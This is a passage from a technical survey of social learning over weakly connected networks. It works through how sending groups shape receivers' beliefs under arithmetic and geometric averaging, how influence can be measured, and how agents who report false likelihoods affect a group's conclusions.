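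The bound is loose. For agent 3 in the small network, the walk takes 3.3 steps on average, so with $\gamma=0.1$ the bound allows its belief in hypothesis 1 to be anywhere between 0 and 0.67. In fact, a long run of heads can raise this belief only to 0.349, and a long run of tails can lower it only to 0.326, so it stays within 0.02 of one third. In the network of eight agents, the walks take 2.2, 4.6 and 3.1 steps on average. With $\gamma=0.1$ the margins are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, and the theorem constrains agent 7's belief only weakly. Salami and colleagues simulated this case with coins that did distinguish the three hypotheses. The receivers gave their observations a weight of 0.1, and their beliefs stayed close to the mixture.

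A receiver with a small enough $\gamma$ stays near the mixture but does not strictly converge to it, contrary to what Salami and colleagues write. The argument by contradiction works for any fixed $\gamma$ above zero, so agent 3's belief never settles, although a small $\gamma$ keeps its swings very small. The belief converges exactly only if the weight on new data fades to zero over time.

Damping also removes the receiver's remaining belief in its own true hypothesis. If agent 3 gives its observations a weight of one half or less, its data can no longer offset the belief lost through averaging. With $\gamma=0.1$, its belief in hypothesis 3 shrinks by about a quarter per round. The comparison with self-control is misleading here because a person who discounts a new observation in favour of long experience relies on their own evidence, while the old belief that agent 3 protects comes almost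 entirely from the senders.

### Whether "mind control" is the right phrase

Salami and colleagues call the outcome of their theorem "total influence" or "mind control". The result supports the stronger phrase because the receivers' starting beliefs do not affect their final ones, and the senders need only a tiny share of attention from the receivers, who become certain that the truth is false. Without the senders, the receivers in the simulation would have kept a belief of one third in their own true hypothesis forever.

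But under this premise, the receivers' data fit the senders' truths exactly as well as their own, so the receivers could not have learned which is right by observing or by talking among themselves. They lose only a starting belief that they had no evidence for. The paper's abstract goes further and describes an effect on learning "regardless of their local observations". *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (Salami, Ying and Sayed, 2018) also goes further, with the example of agents who believe that it is raining while they observe sunny conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can see the sun, because that agent can tell sun from rain.

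The phrase fits better in cases outside the theorem, where a receiver's own evidence points to its truth. Agent 3 gives up its truth despite the evidence of its own coin if it listens to the senders enough or discounts its observations enough. In both cases, however, it sets those weights itself. The senders report their honest beliefs and need not know that they have followers. A later section discusses a separate question from the 2018 paper, whether senders could deliberately bring about particular beliefs by influencing those weights.

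### When the senders are right

The same formula describes a benign case, in which every sending group has the same truth as the receivers. Each column of $W$ then puts all its weight on that truth, and every receiver becomes certain of it. The premise holds automatically, regardless of the quality of the receivers' data. For example, people without any instruments can learn the weather in their town from a local weather service that never hears from them.

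This works only if each sending group can identify the truth from its own members' data, because evidence that only a receiver has never reaches the senders. If the only rain gauge in the town belongs to a follower, the weather service may never learn that it is raining, and the follower may not learn it either if they trust the service too much.

If only some of the senders are right, the receivers place only part of their belief on the truth. Suppose hypothesis 1 were also true for agents 6 to 8, but their data still could not distinguish it from hypothesis 2. Their beliefs in the truth would then be 0.55, 0.65 and 0.78. Agent 8 would do best only because it gives more of its weight to the senders that happen to share its true hypothesis.

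Ying and Sayed note that one-way links can also reduce the harm done by outlier data. In their model, agents estimate an unknown quantity from a stream of noisy data instead of choosing among hypotheses, and each receiver ends up close to an average of the senders' estimates, again with weights from $W$. If an agent with a faulty instrument only receives, it does not harm the senders' estimates, and its own estimate comes from agents whose instruments work.

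## Influential groups under geometric averaging

Under arithmetic averaging, a receiving agent can divide its belief forever between the hypotheses that are true for the sending groups it follows. Matta and colleagues studied the same one-way networks with geometric averaging and found that each receiving agent becomes certain of a single hypothesis. Two receiving agents that follow the same sending groups can become certain of different hypotheses, and a receiving agent can become certain of one that no sending group believes.

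### The hypothesis each receiver ends up with

If the agents only averaged their opinions, the opinion of sending agent $l$ would have a fixed weight in the final opinion of receiving agent $k$. This weight, $\omega(l,k)$, is the influence of $l$ on $k$. It equals agent $l$'s centrality within its own group multiplied by the group's total influence on $k$, which is the sum of the group's entries in the column of $W$ for agent $k$. The influences on each receiver add up to one.

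Each receiver then has its own weighted divergence for every hypothesis:

$$d_{\text{ave},k}(\theta)=\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{senders}}\omega(l,k)\,d_l(\theta)$$

Here $d_l(\theta)$ measures how far $\theta$ is from the actual distribution of agent $l$'s data, which need not match any of the hypotheses. Receiver $k$ becomes certain of the hypothesis $\theta_k^\star$ with the smallest weighted divergence. Its belief in any other hypothesis falls exponentially:

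$$\frac{\log\mu_{k,i}(\theta)}{i}\;\longrightarrow\;d_{\text{ave},k}(\theta_k^\star)-d_{\text{ave},k}(\theta)$$

The theorem requires finite divergences, positive starting beliefs, observations that are independent from round to round, and a single hypothesis with the smallest value. In an earlier conference paper, *Exponential Collapse of Social Beliefs over Weakly-Connected Heterogeneous Networks*, Matta, Santos and Sayed expect ties for the smallest value to be rare because they require an exact coincidence between the network's weights and the divergences. But ties also arise whenever no sender can tell two hypotheses apart, as in the two-by-two grid of Lalitha and colleagues, where the follower never settled.

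The proof starts from the same sum as for strongly connected networks, in which an observation by agent $l$ has the weight $[A^n](l,k)$ after $n$ averaging steps. On a weakly connected network this weight tends to $\omega(l,k)$ if $l$ is a sender and to zero if $l$ is a receiver. Putting these limits into the sum and applying the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac1i\log\frac{\mu_{k,i}(\theta)}{\mu_{k,i}(\theta')}\;\longrightarrow\;d_{\text{ave},k}(\theta')-d_{\text{ave},k}(\theta)$$

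If $\theta'$ is the hypothesis with the smallest weighted divergence, the right-hand side is negative for every other $\theta$, so the belief in each of them tends to zero.

With only one sending group, the influences are the centralities within that group. Its followers become certain of the same hypothesis as the group, at the same rate, even if they have no instruments of their own.

### Why the receiver's own data drop out

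In the three-agent network of Salami and colleagues, agent 3 gives itself a weight of 0.7. Each of its own observations therefore has a weight of 0.7 in the round it arrives, then 0.49, then 0.34, and so on. The total weight of these observations never exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whereas the total weight of the senders' observations grows by almost one every round.

Under arithmetic averaging, the coin flips kept agent 3's belief swinging indefinitely. Under geometric averaging, even an endless run of heads could multiply the odds of hypothesis 3 against hypothesis 1 by at most five, and the senders' evidence typically outweighs the coin after about a dozen rounds.

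The senders have coins too. Agent 1's lands heads with probability 0.10 under hypothesis 1, its truth, and with probability 0.35 and 0.45 under hypotheses 2 and 3. For agent 2, whose truth is hypothesis 2, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Agent 1 has a third of the influence on agent 3 and agent 2 has two thirds, which gives these weighted divergences:

| Hypothesis | Divergence for agent 1 | Divergence for agent 2 | Weighted divergence for agent 3 |
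|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.026 | 0.115 |

Agent 3 becomes certain of hypothesis 1, although the agent who believes hypothesis 2 has twice as much influence. Agent 1's coin is much better evidence against hypothesis 2 than agent 2's is against hypothesis 1. Under arithmetic averaging, the strength of the senders' evidence does not affect their followers' final beliefs.

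If agent 3 paid less attention to the senders, the result would only take longer. With weights of 0.001 and 0.002 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, agent 3's past observations would have a total weight of about 330, and the coin would keep hypothesis 3 ahead for about 1,600 rounds.

The phrase "mind control" therefore fits geometric averaging better, because the theorem also covers receivers whose own data are evidence against the senders' hypothesis. These receivers could resist only by observing something impossible under that hypothesis, and the assumption of finite divergences excludes this case.

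### Two groups that disagree

Matta and colleagues work out an example with three hypotheses, under which readings have a mean of $-\Delta$, 0 or $+\Delta$ and a variance of one. Group 1's readings have mean $-\Delta$ and group 2's have mean $+\Delta$. If group 1 has a share $x$ of the influence on a receiver, that receiver's weighted divergences are

$$d_{\text{ave}}(-\Delta)=2\Delta^2(1-x),\qquad d_{\text{ave}}(0)=\frac{\Delta^2}{2},\qquad d_{\text{ave}}(+\Delta)=2\Delta^2x$$

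The first is the smallest only if $x$ is above 0.75, and the last only if $x$ is below 0.25. If $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the receiver becomes certain of 0, which neither group promotes.

With normal distributions of equal variance, a receiver always chooses the hypothesis closest to the influence-weighted mean of the senders' readings, here $\Delta(1-2x)$. At $x=0.75$, this mean is $-\Delta/2$, halfway between the first two hypotheses. The threshold is therefore 0.75 for every $\Delta$, but a receiver above it rejects 0 at a rate of $2\Delta^2(x-0.75)$ per round, which increases with $\Delta$. With $\Delta=1$, the receiver reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 against 0 in about 23 rounds if $x$ is 0.9, and in about 345 rounds if $x$ is 0.76.

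The 0.75 threshold also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Without the hypothesis 0, a receiver would follow any group with more than half of the influence. Adding $-\Delta/2$ and $+\Delta/2$ to the original list would raise the threshold to 0.875. A finer list makes it harder for one group to win a receiver over completely, because an intermediate hypothesis nearly always fits the mixed evidence better.

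Matta and colleagues call this the "truth-is-somewhere-in-between" effect and compare it to a football bet, where someone who hears from one side that team A will win and from the other that team B will win bets on a draw. They describe the choice as conservative and the receiver as agnostic, but an agnostic would be unsure, and this receiver is certain of a draw that nobody predicted. The truth also doesn't have to lie in between. If the receiver's own readings had mean $+\Delta$, it would still become certain of 0.

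### Three simulated networks

Matta and colleagues simulated the example on three random networks. Within each sending group, any two agents had a 0.7 chance of being linked, and each agent gave equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. The researchers linked receivers to members of each group at random, with a probability they chose.

In the first network, group 1 was three times as large as group 2, and a receiver was equally likely to link to any sender. Three of the four receivers became certain of $-\Delta$. The fourth, agent 17, became certain of 0 because group 1 had only 0.645 of the influence on it. Given the group sizes, group 1's expected share of the influence on each receiver was about three quarters, which is exactly the dividing line between the two outcomes. Chance differences in the links therefore decided which receivers followed the majority, and another random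 draw might have led more of them to 0.

In the second network the groups were equally large, but a receiver linked to each member of group 1 with probability 0.9 and to each member of group 2 with probability 0.1. All receivers became certain of $-\Delta$. Agent 10 favoured 0 for the first half of the simulation and converged much more slowly than the others, consistent with the speed formula for a receiver only slightly above 0.75. Matta and colleagues call this network a "filter bubble". More links help group 1 as much as more members would, because only its total influence on a receiver matters.

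The third network had groups of equal size with equal chances of a link, and its receivers tended towards certainty of 0. Matta and colleagues ran these simulations to illustrate a theorem, so the results don't show how often each outcome would occur across many networks.

### What depends on the rule and what on the network

Each group's influence on each receiver depends only on the network, so it is the same under both rules, but the rule determines how it affects the receiver's beliefs. The example here uses the network of eight agents from the previous section, with $\Delta = 1$. The first sending group's readings have mean $-\Delta$, and the second's have mean $+\Delta$. The arithmetic column also assumes that the receivers' own readings cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

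| Receiver | Influence of the first group | Final beliefs in −Δ, 0 and +Δ, arithmetic | Final belief, geometric | Rounds to odds of 1,000 to 1, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 | 0.55 | 0.55, 0, 0.45 | Certain of 0 | 18 |
| Agent 7 | 0.65 | 0.65, 0, 0.35 | Certain of 0 | 33 |
| Agent 8 | 0.78 | 0.78, 0, 0.22 | Certain of −Δ | 107 |

Arithmetic averaging makes all three receivers certain that hypothesis 0 is false, whereas geometric averaging makes two of them certain that it is true. The receivers disagree under both rules, but only in degree under arithmetic averaging. Under geometric averaging, a small difference in influence can make two agents certain of different things.

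The earlier conference paper tested both rules on one network with nine agents and five hypotheses, each a normal distribution with a different mean. Hypothesis 5 was true for one sending group, hypothesis 3 for the other, and hypothesis 2 for the receivers, agents 7 to 9. Under geometric averaging, agent 9 became certain of hypothesis 3, while agents 7 and 8 became certain of hypothesis 4, which was not true for any group. Under arithmetic averaging, the receivers divided their belief between hypotheses 3 and 5. Matta and colleagues describe choosing a compromise as an improved ability to resist mind control. Agents 7 and 8 did avoid adopting either sending group's view under geometric averaging, but no receiver kept any belief in hypothesis 2 under either rule.

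On a strongly connected network, the choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging mainly affects how fast agents learn. Kayaalp and colleagues found that under arithmetic averaging, one very self-confident agent with little ability to learn slows down everyone in the network. Under geometric averaging, the other agents can limit the slowdown by giving that agent's beliefs little weight.

On a one-way network, an agent of this kind can also affect what its followers believe. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with means 0 and 0.5, and A is true. Agent 1 takes useful readings. Agent 2 has a broken instrument, ignores the other agents and always holds a belief of 0.99 in B. Agent 3 has no useful data and follows both with the same weights as before. Under arithmetic averaging, agent 3's belief in B settles at 0.66. Under geometric averaging, agent 2 contributes a fixed amount to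 agent 3's log-odds, while agent 1's contribution grows by 0.042 per round. The two contributions cancel after about 75 rounds, and agent 3 eventually becomes certain of A. Agent 2 could prevent this only if its belief in A were exactly zero.

### Followers who hear about one hypothesis only

Matta and colleagues assume that agents share their full beliefs, and Bordignon and colleagues assume that the network is strongly connected. The derivation below, which appears in neither paper, combines their results to work out what happens in a one-way network with partial sharing.

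Let every agent, sender or receiver, share its belief in the same hypothesis $s$ and use the simple rule with the even split. From the second round on, each agent's log-odds for $s$ against its rival $\bar s$, the even mixture of the other hypotheses, then follow the recursion

$$\lambda_{k,i}=\sum_l a(l,k)\left[\lambda_{l,i-1}+\log\frac{L_l(\xi_{l,i}\mid s)}{\bar L_l(\xi_{l,i})}\right]$$

Bordignon and colleagues obtain this recursion from the even split and geometric averaging alone, and it holds for any weights that add up to one for each listener. They use strong connection only in the next step, where the powers of the weight matrix converge to the centralities. The argument in that step requires only that the powers converge. On a weakly connected network they converge to the influences $\omega(l,k)$, so for every receiver

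$$\frac{\lambda_{k,i}}{i}\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{senders}}\omega(l,k)\,\bigl[d_l(\bar s)-d_l(s)\bigr]$$

A receiver accepts the shared hypothesis if this sum is positive and rejects it if it is negative, regardless of its own data. The result assumes finite divergences, positive starting beliefs, observations that are independent across rounds, and no exact tie. It doesn't cover the own-belief rule, under which agents do not treat all unshared hypotheses alike.

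In the example with two groups, suppose that everyone shares the belief in $-\Delta$. The rival is then an even mixture of 0 and $+\Delta$. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be its divergences from the data of groups 1 and 2. A receiver accepts $-\Delta$ if

$$\frac{x}{1-x}>\frac{2\Delta^2-G_2}{G_1}$$

Numerical integration gives the influence that group 1 needs:

| Δ | Influence needed when agents share only −Δ | Influence needed under full sharing |
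|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Very large | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The limits of small and large $\Delta$ can be checked by hand. When $\Delta$ is small, the mixture is almost the same as a single normal distribution with mean $\Delta/2$, so the dividing line for the weighted mean of the readings is $-\Delta/4$, halfway between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta/2$. This corresponds to $x=0.625$. When $\Delta$ is large, the mixture fits each group's data about as well as its closer component does, apart from a negligible constant of $\log 2$. Group 1's data are closer to the component at 0, so $G_1\approx\Delta^2/2$. Group 2's data match the component at $+\Delta$, so $G_2$ is negligible beside $2\Delta^2$. The ratio therefore tends to 4, and $x$ to 0.8.

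Partial sharing thus makes it easier for group 1 to convince a follower when $\Delta$ is below about 2.2, and harder when $\Delta$ is larger. Agent 8, with an influence of 0.78, becomes certain of $-\Delta$ under full sharing for every $\Delta$, but rejects $-\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is 5 and the agents share only their belief in $-\Delta$.

If the agents share their belief in 0 instead, every receiver comes to reject 0 and divide its belief equally between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, however the influence is split between the groups. The divergence of 0 is $\Delta^2/2$ for both groups. The rival, an even mixture of $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, also has the same divergence for both, equal to the information that one reading gives about a fair choice between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. That information is at most $\tfrac12\log(1+\Delta^2)$, which is less than $\Delta^2/2$. With $\Delta=1$, the mixture's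 divergence is 0.34 and that of 0 is 0.5, so the log-odds against 0 grow by 0.16 per round.

A receiver for whom the two groups are roughly in balance is certain of 0 under full sharing. In three separate runs with $\Delta=1$, one for each hypothesis, the same receiver would reject all three hypotheses. In the strongly connected network of the running example, by contrast, separate runs led the group to accept both A and B.

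Followers also lose the one guarantee of partial sharing, that a group which shares its beliefs about the true hypothesis almost always accepts it. If hypothesis 0 is true for the followers and everyone shares their belief about it, the followers still become certain that it is false, although their own readings fit it better than any other hypothesis.

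## Limits of influence and ways to measure it

The senders in the last two sections reported their beliefs honestly and didn't try to steer anyone. In their 2018 paper, Salami and colleagues ask what senders could achieve if they tried. A sender can't set the weight a receiver gives it, but advertising or a better reputation may change how far the receiver trusts it. The paper therefore treats the weights from senders to receivers as adjustable and the weights among receivers as fixed. Each receiver's total weight on senders also stays fixed, so a campaign can change only how the receiver divides that total among them.

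### Which beliefs senders can produce

As in the earlier theorem on arithmetic averaging, the receivers' data can't tell the senders' truths apart, so each receiver's belief settles at the weighted average of the beliefs it hears. Suppose each sending group has a different truth, and the senders want receiver $k$ to end up with a belief of $q_k(s)$ in the truth of group $s$. The receivers that $k$ listens to, including $k$ itself, supply part of this belief. Group $s$ has to supply the rest, so $k$ must give it this much attention:

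$$g_k(s)=q_k(s)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{receivers}}a(j,k)\,q_j(s)$$

Salami and colleagues proved that senders can produce a set of target beliefs exactly when $g_k(s)$ is positive for every group that $k$ hears and zero for every group that it doesn't hear. How $k$ divides its attention among the members of one group makes no difference, because they all end up with the same belief.

Their example has the same two sending groups as the earlier network of eight agents, but the receivers have new links and each hears both groups.

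| Listener | Agent 6 | Agent 7 | Agent 8 | All senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Agent 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the senders want agents 6, 7 and 8 to hold beliefs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 in the first group's true hypothesis. For agent 7, the receivers contribute $0.3\times0.8+0.2\times0.7+0.2\times0.75=0.53$. To reach 0.7, it must give 0.17 of its attention to the first group, which leaves 0.13 for the second. The weights for agents 6 and 8 are also positive, so the targets are attainable.

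Targets of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 for agents 6, 7 and 8 can't be reached. The receivers now contribute 0.34 to agent 7's belief, which is more than 0.2, so agent 7 would have to give the first group a weight of −0.14. Raising agent 7's target wouldn't help. With agents 6 and 8 at 0.8 and 0.3, agent 7's belief has to be above 0.375, but agent 8 can stay at 0.3 only if agent 7's belief is below 0.367.

Salami and colleagues describe the links among receivers as resistance to manipulation. Agent 7 gives 0.8 of its attention to others, with 0.5 going to receivers and 0.3 to senders. If the neighbouring receivers' beliefs are 0.8 and 0.3, no campaign can move agent 7's belief outside the range from 0.375 to 0.75. If agent 7 listened only to senders and itself, its belief could be anything between 0 and 1.

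This resistance limits how differently senders can treat receivers who listen to one another. It doesn't protect the receivers' own truth, and it doesn't stop senders from giving all of them the same belief. If every receiver has the same target $q(s)$, and $k$ gives a share $r_k$ of its attention to receivers, the condition simplifies to

$$g_k(s)=(1-r_k)\,q(s)$$

For a receiver that hears no senders, $r_k$ is one and the right-hand side is zero, as the condition requires. For any other receiver, the right-hand side is positive for every group whose truth has a positive target, so the receiver must hear all of them. A uniform belief spread over all the senders' truths therefore requires each receiver to hear either every sending group or none. In the new network, the senders could give all three receivers a belief of 0.2 in the first group's truth. Agent 6 would divide its 0.6 into 0.12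 and 0.48, agent 7 its 0.3 into 0.06 and 0.24, and agent 8 its 0.4 into 0.08 and 0.32. This was impossible in the earlier network because agent 8 heard only the first group.

Salami and colleagues also let the senders change how much attention receivers give one another. Neighbours then cannot keep a receiver that hears every group from its target, since a campaign can make their weights as small as necessary. A receiver that hears no sender must still end up with a belief between those of its neighbours. In one example, the targets for agents 6, 7 and 8 were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and agent 8 heard only the other two. The closest approximation gave 0.17, 0.27 and 0.27, so agents 6 and 7 also missed their targets because agent 8's was unattainable.

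Under geometric averaging, the same equations limit each group's share of the influence on a receiver. In the example with means $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, a group needs more than 0.75 of the influence on a receiver to make it certain of the group's hypothesis. If the first group has more than 0.75 of the influence on agent 6, it has at least $0.3\times0.75/0.8\approx0.28$ of the influence on agent 7. The second group can then have at most about 0.72 of the influence on agent 7, so no campaign could make these two agents certain of opposite hypotheses.

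A real campaign would need to know every weight among the receivers and persuade each receiver to adopt precise new weights. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which outcomes are impossible than for planning a campaign.

### Reading influence from a receiver's beliefs

An observer may want to infer which senders produced a receiver's beliefs. With arithmetic averaging, and under the premise about the receivers' data, this is easy. A receiver that settles on beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 in two groups' truths gets 0.55 of its influence from one group and 0.45 from the other. With geometric averaging, the receiver ends up certain of one hypothesis, so its final beliefs reveal much less about these shares. But Matta and colleagues showed that the shares can be inferred from how fast the receiver rejects the other hypotheses.

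Let $x_s$ be the share of the influence on receiver $k$ that comes from group $s$. If all members of a group have the same kind of data and the same models, the earlier formula for the speed becomes

$$\frac{\log\mu_{k,i}(\theta)}{i}\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_s x_s\,\bigl[d_s(\theta_k^\star)-d_s(\theta)\bigr]$$

where $\theta_k^\star$ is the hypothesis that the receiver accepts. The observer measures the left-hand side from the beliefs that the receiver shares. They need no data from the senders, but they must know every group's divergence from every hypothesis. The only unknowns are then the shares.

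Suppose two groups' readings have means of 1 and 2 and a variance of one, and these two means are the only hypotheses. If the first group's share $x$ is above one half, the receiver becomes certain of the first hypothesis, and the logarithm of its belief in the second falls by $x-0.5$ per round. A fall of 20 in 100 rounds therefore indicates a share of 0.7. Matta and colleagues simulated this case with four receivers, and the estimates approached the true shares, but convergence is slow. If each group were a single agent, the estimate of 0.7 would typically be off by about 0.08 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 10,000.

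Even when a receiver settles on a compromise, its beliefs can be used to measure each group's influence on it. Agent 6 in the table of the previous section became certain of 0. Its belief in $-1$ falls at a rate of 0.4 and its belief in $+1$ at a rate of 0.6. Either rate is enough to calculate the first group's share of 0.55, so the other can be used as a check.

With $H$ hypotheses, the observer can measure $H-1$ rates, and the groups' shares must add up to one. This gives $H$ equations, so the observer can determine the shares of at most $H$ groups. If the receiver is deciding a yes-or-no question, the observer can therefore determine the influence of at most two groups.

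Having enough hypotheses doesn't guarantee that the influence shares can be recovered. If all groups use the same normal distributions with variance one, the differences between a receiver's weighted divergences depend only on the influence-weighted mean of the senders' readings. Suppose three groups have means of −1, 0 and 1. Shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give a weighted mean of zero, and so do shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The receiver rejects the false hypotheses at the same rates in both cases, so an observer can't distinguish them by collecting more data or adding more hypotheses of this kind.

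With three or more groups, the method works only if the groups' models differ. Matta and colleagues proved that the equations almost always have a unique solution if there are at least as many hypotheses as groups and the divergences vary without any fixed relation to one another. In principle, small differences are enough. In one simulation with three groups and three hypotheses, they shifted the mean that each group expected under each hypothesis by a random amount, typically about 0.14. The estimated shares converged to the true ones, although all three groups received the same kind of data. Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions*, obtained the same result with shifts of at most 0.1. In both simulations, however, the observer knew the shifts exactly. An outsider who was slightly wrong about the groups' models could get the shares badly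 wrong, because only these small differences distinguish one set of shares from another.

### Finding influencers in a whole network

An observer who sees what *everyone* shares can do without the models. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs*, estimate both the weights and the quality of each agent's evidence from the agents' shared beliefs alone. Their agents form a strongly connected network and use the adaptive rule, which discounts old evidence. If $\lambda_{k,i}$ is the log-odds that agent $k$ shares in round $i$, and $x_{k,i}$ is its new evidence, then

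$$\lambda_{k,i}=(1-\delta)\sum_l a(l,k)\,\lambda_{l,i-1}+\delta\,x_{k,i}$$

The observer doesn't know the evidence, but its average is constant. Subtracting each agent's average log-odds over the last $M$ rounds removes this constant and leaves the fluctuations. A speaker's fluctuations affect its listeners' log-odds one round later. With $\delta=0.05$, if agent $l$'s log-odds are one unit above their average and agent $k$ gives $l$ a weight of 0.3, then $k$'s log-odds in the next round are on average 0.285 higher than if $l$'s had been at their average. The algorithm adjusts its estimated weights in small steps until they predict these fluctuations as well as possible. The part of an agent's average log-odds that the weights don't explain must come from its own evidence, and this part gives the divergences.

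The method works only if each agent's evidence varies at least partly independently of the others'. If two agents' log-odds always moved together, the observer couldn't tell which of them was influencing a third agent.

Shumovskaia and colleagues define an agent's influence as its centrality multiplied by the sum of its divergences over all false hypotheses. In the earlier example of an expert in the least central position, the expert's influence is $0.2\times1=0.2$, while the other two agents have 0.05 and 0.03. The measure reflects an agent's evidence as well as its position. It still overstates how much a central expert adds to accuracy, for the reason Scala and colleagues gave.

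In a simulation with 20 agents and five hypotheses, the algorithm recovered the weights almost perfectly using a window of 50 rounds. Its estimates of influence were less exact for some agents but still identified the few well-informed agents who contributed most. The algorithm can also track a network whose links change, though it has to start learning again after each change.

The researchers then tested the algorithm on three Twitter networks of 20, 26 and 28 users, built around the businessman Elon Musk, the journalist Maggie Haberman and the columnist Ben Shapiro. The first covered tweets about cryptocurrency from 2017 to 2022, and the other two covered tweets about the sitting US president. A language model rated how positive each tweet was, and this rating served as the user's belief that the topic is "good". In all three networks, the algorithm ranked the public figure as the most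 influential user and gave the highest centrality to the user with the most followers within the network.

Random guessing would find the right person in all three networks about once in 14,560 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but it is weak evidence that the method measures influence. The researchers chose each network to contain one famous person among accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers, and counting followers would have identified the same users as most central. Nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers assumed that users divide their attention equally among the accounts they follow. The sentiment ratings are also a crude measure of belief. For example, a tweet that mostly reported a fall in bitcoin's price counted as a belief of 0.02 that bitcoin is good.

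Another problem is that the researchers set $\delta$ to 0.0001, with one round per day. At that value, the influence of initial beliefs takes about 10,000 days, or 27 years, to fade. The theory assumes that it has already faded, but the tweets cover little more than five years.

### Spotting agents who mislead

Estimates of each agent's average evidence could also help find malicious agents. On average, the evidence of an honest agent with correct models never counts against the truth, so an agent whose average evidence does is suspect.

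In the running example, where A is true and B is its only rival, an honest agent's evidence for A averages 0.125 per round. The average is −0.125 for a saboteur who swaps the two models before reporting, and −0.075 for an honest agent whose instrument reads 0.4 too high. A negative average shows that something is wrong with an agent, but not whether the agent is lying.

The observer also has to know which hypothesis is true, or assume that the group's conclusion is right. If the saboteurs hold more than half of the total centrality, the group accepts B, and the honest agents look malicious.

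### What would change if one agent's belief were fixed

Two people may hold similar opinions because one influences the other, or because they watch the same television channel. Kayaalp and Sayed (2023), in *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, distinguish these cases with a thought experiment. They fix agent $m$'s belief permanently, leave everything else in the network unchanged, and calculate how much agent $k$'s long-run belief in the truth changes. If $k$ merely has the same sources as $m$, its belief does not change.

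Their agents use geometric averaging on a strongly connected network and would all learn the truth without the intervention. With the intervention, agent $k$'s expected log-odds for the truth against a false hypothesis $\theta$ tend to

$$\log\frac{\mu_m(\theta_0)}{\mu_m(\theta)}+\sum_{l\neq m}n_{kl}\,d_l(\theta)$$

The first term is the fixed agent's own log-odds. In the second, $n_{kl}$ is the average number of visits to agent $l$ that a random walk from $k$ makes before reaching $m$, not counting the start. As before, the walk moves from listener to speaker. It always reaches $m$ eventually, so the sum is finite. A single agent who stops learning therefore prevents everyone else from becoming certain of the truth, however long they keep observing.

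The influence of $m$ on $k$ is one minus $k$'s belief in the true hypothesis, computed from these log-odds. It depends on the belief at which $m$ is fixed. To get a single number, Kayaalp and Sayed fix $m$ at equal belief in every hypothesis. The table gives the values from their formula for the three-agent network with centralities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two hypotheses and a divergence of 0.125 for every agent. With two hypotheses, the largest possible value is 0.5.

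| Fixed agent | Centrality | Influence on agent 1 | Influence on agent 2 | Influence on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | – | 0.43 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | – |

Agent 1 is the most central, but agent 2 has more influence on the other two agents because they hear only agent 2 and themselves.

The ranking changes again if the agents differ in what they know. Suppose the three weather stations have to decide only between rain and cloud, and station 3 has the only instrument that can tell the two apart. Station 3 is the least central, but it is now the most influential. Fixing its belief at one half leaves the other two stations with no evidence, so its influence on each is 0.5. Fixing station 1's belief instead changes station 2's belief by only 0.09 and station 3's by 0.002.

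In a group where everyone gives the same weights $v(l)$ to the same agents, the second term of the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{v(m)}\sum_{l\neq m}v(l)\,d_l(\theta)$$

An agent's influence rises with its own centrality and falls with the other agents' evidence. With equal centralities and a divergence of 0.125, each agent has an influence of 0.44 on the others in a group of three and 0.002 in a group of 50. A more extreme fixed belief gives an agent more influence. In the group of 50, an agent with a fixed belief of 0.99 in the false hypothesis has an influence of 0.18.

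These figures describe average log-odds, which Kayaalp and Sayed use because they lead to an exact formula. Actual beliefs fluctuate around the values that the averages imply. The calculation also requires all the weights and divergences. To obtain them, Kayaalp and Sayed propose an algorithm that estimates causal influence from recorded exchanges and a map of who is linked to whom. The observer doesn't have to fix anyone's belief in reality, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption that people combine beliefs by geometric averaging.

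## False reports and misread evidence

A strongly connected group that shares its full beliefs can become certain of a false hypothesis even if the problem is globally identifiable. The proofs that such a group learns the truth assume that every agent has correct likelihoods and updates on them honestly, but some agents may lie about their evidence, and honest agents may misread theirs.

### Agents who update on false likelihoods

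*Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) studies dishonest agents who make genuine observations and use geometric averaging like everyone else, but replace their true likelihoods $L_k$ with false ones, $\hat L_k$, in the Bayesian step. There are only two hypotheses. The dishonest agents don't know which is true, but they want the group to choose the wrong one.

The condition for deception follows from the linear recursion for geometric averaging. Each agent's evidence still enters the group's log-odds in proportion to its centrality, but a dishonest agent computes its evidence from false likelihoods. In the long run, the log-odds of the truth $\theta_0$ against the falsehood $\theta$ grow per round by

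$$\sum_{k\text{ honest}}v(k)\,d_k(\theta)\;-\sum_{k\text{ dishonest}}v(k)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\hat L_k(\xi\mid\theta)}{\hat L_k(\xi\mid\theta_0)}\right]$$

where the average is over the agent's real observations. If the first sum is larger, everyone becomes certain of the truth, including the dishonest agents. If the second is larger, everyone becomes certain of the falsehood.

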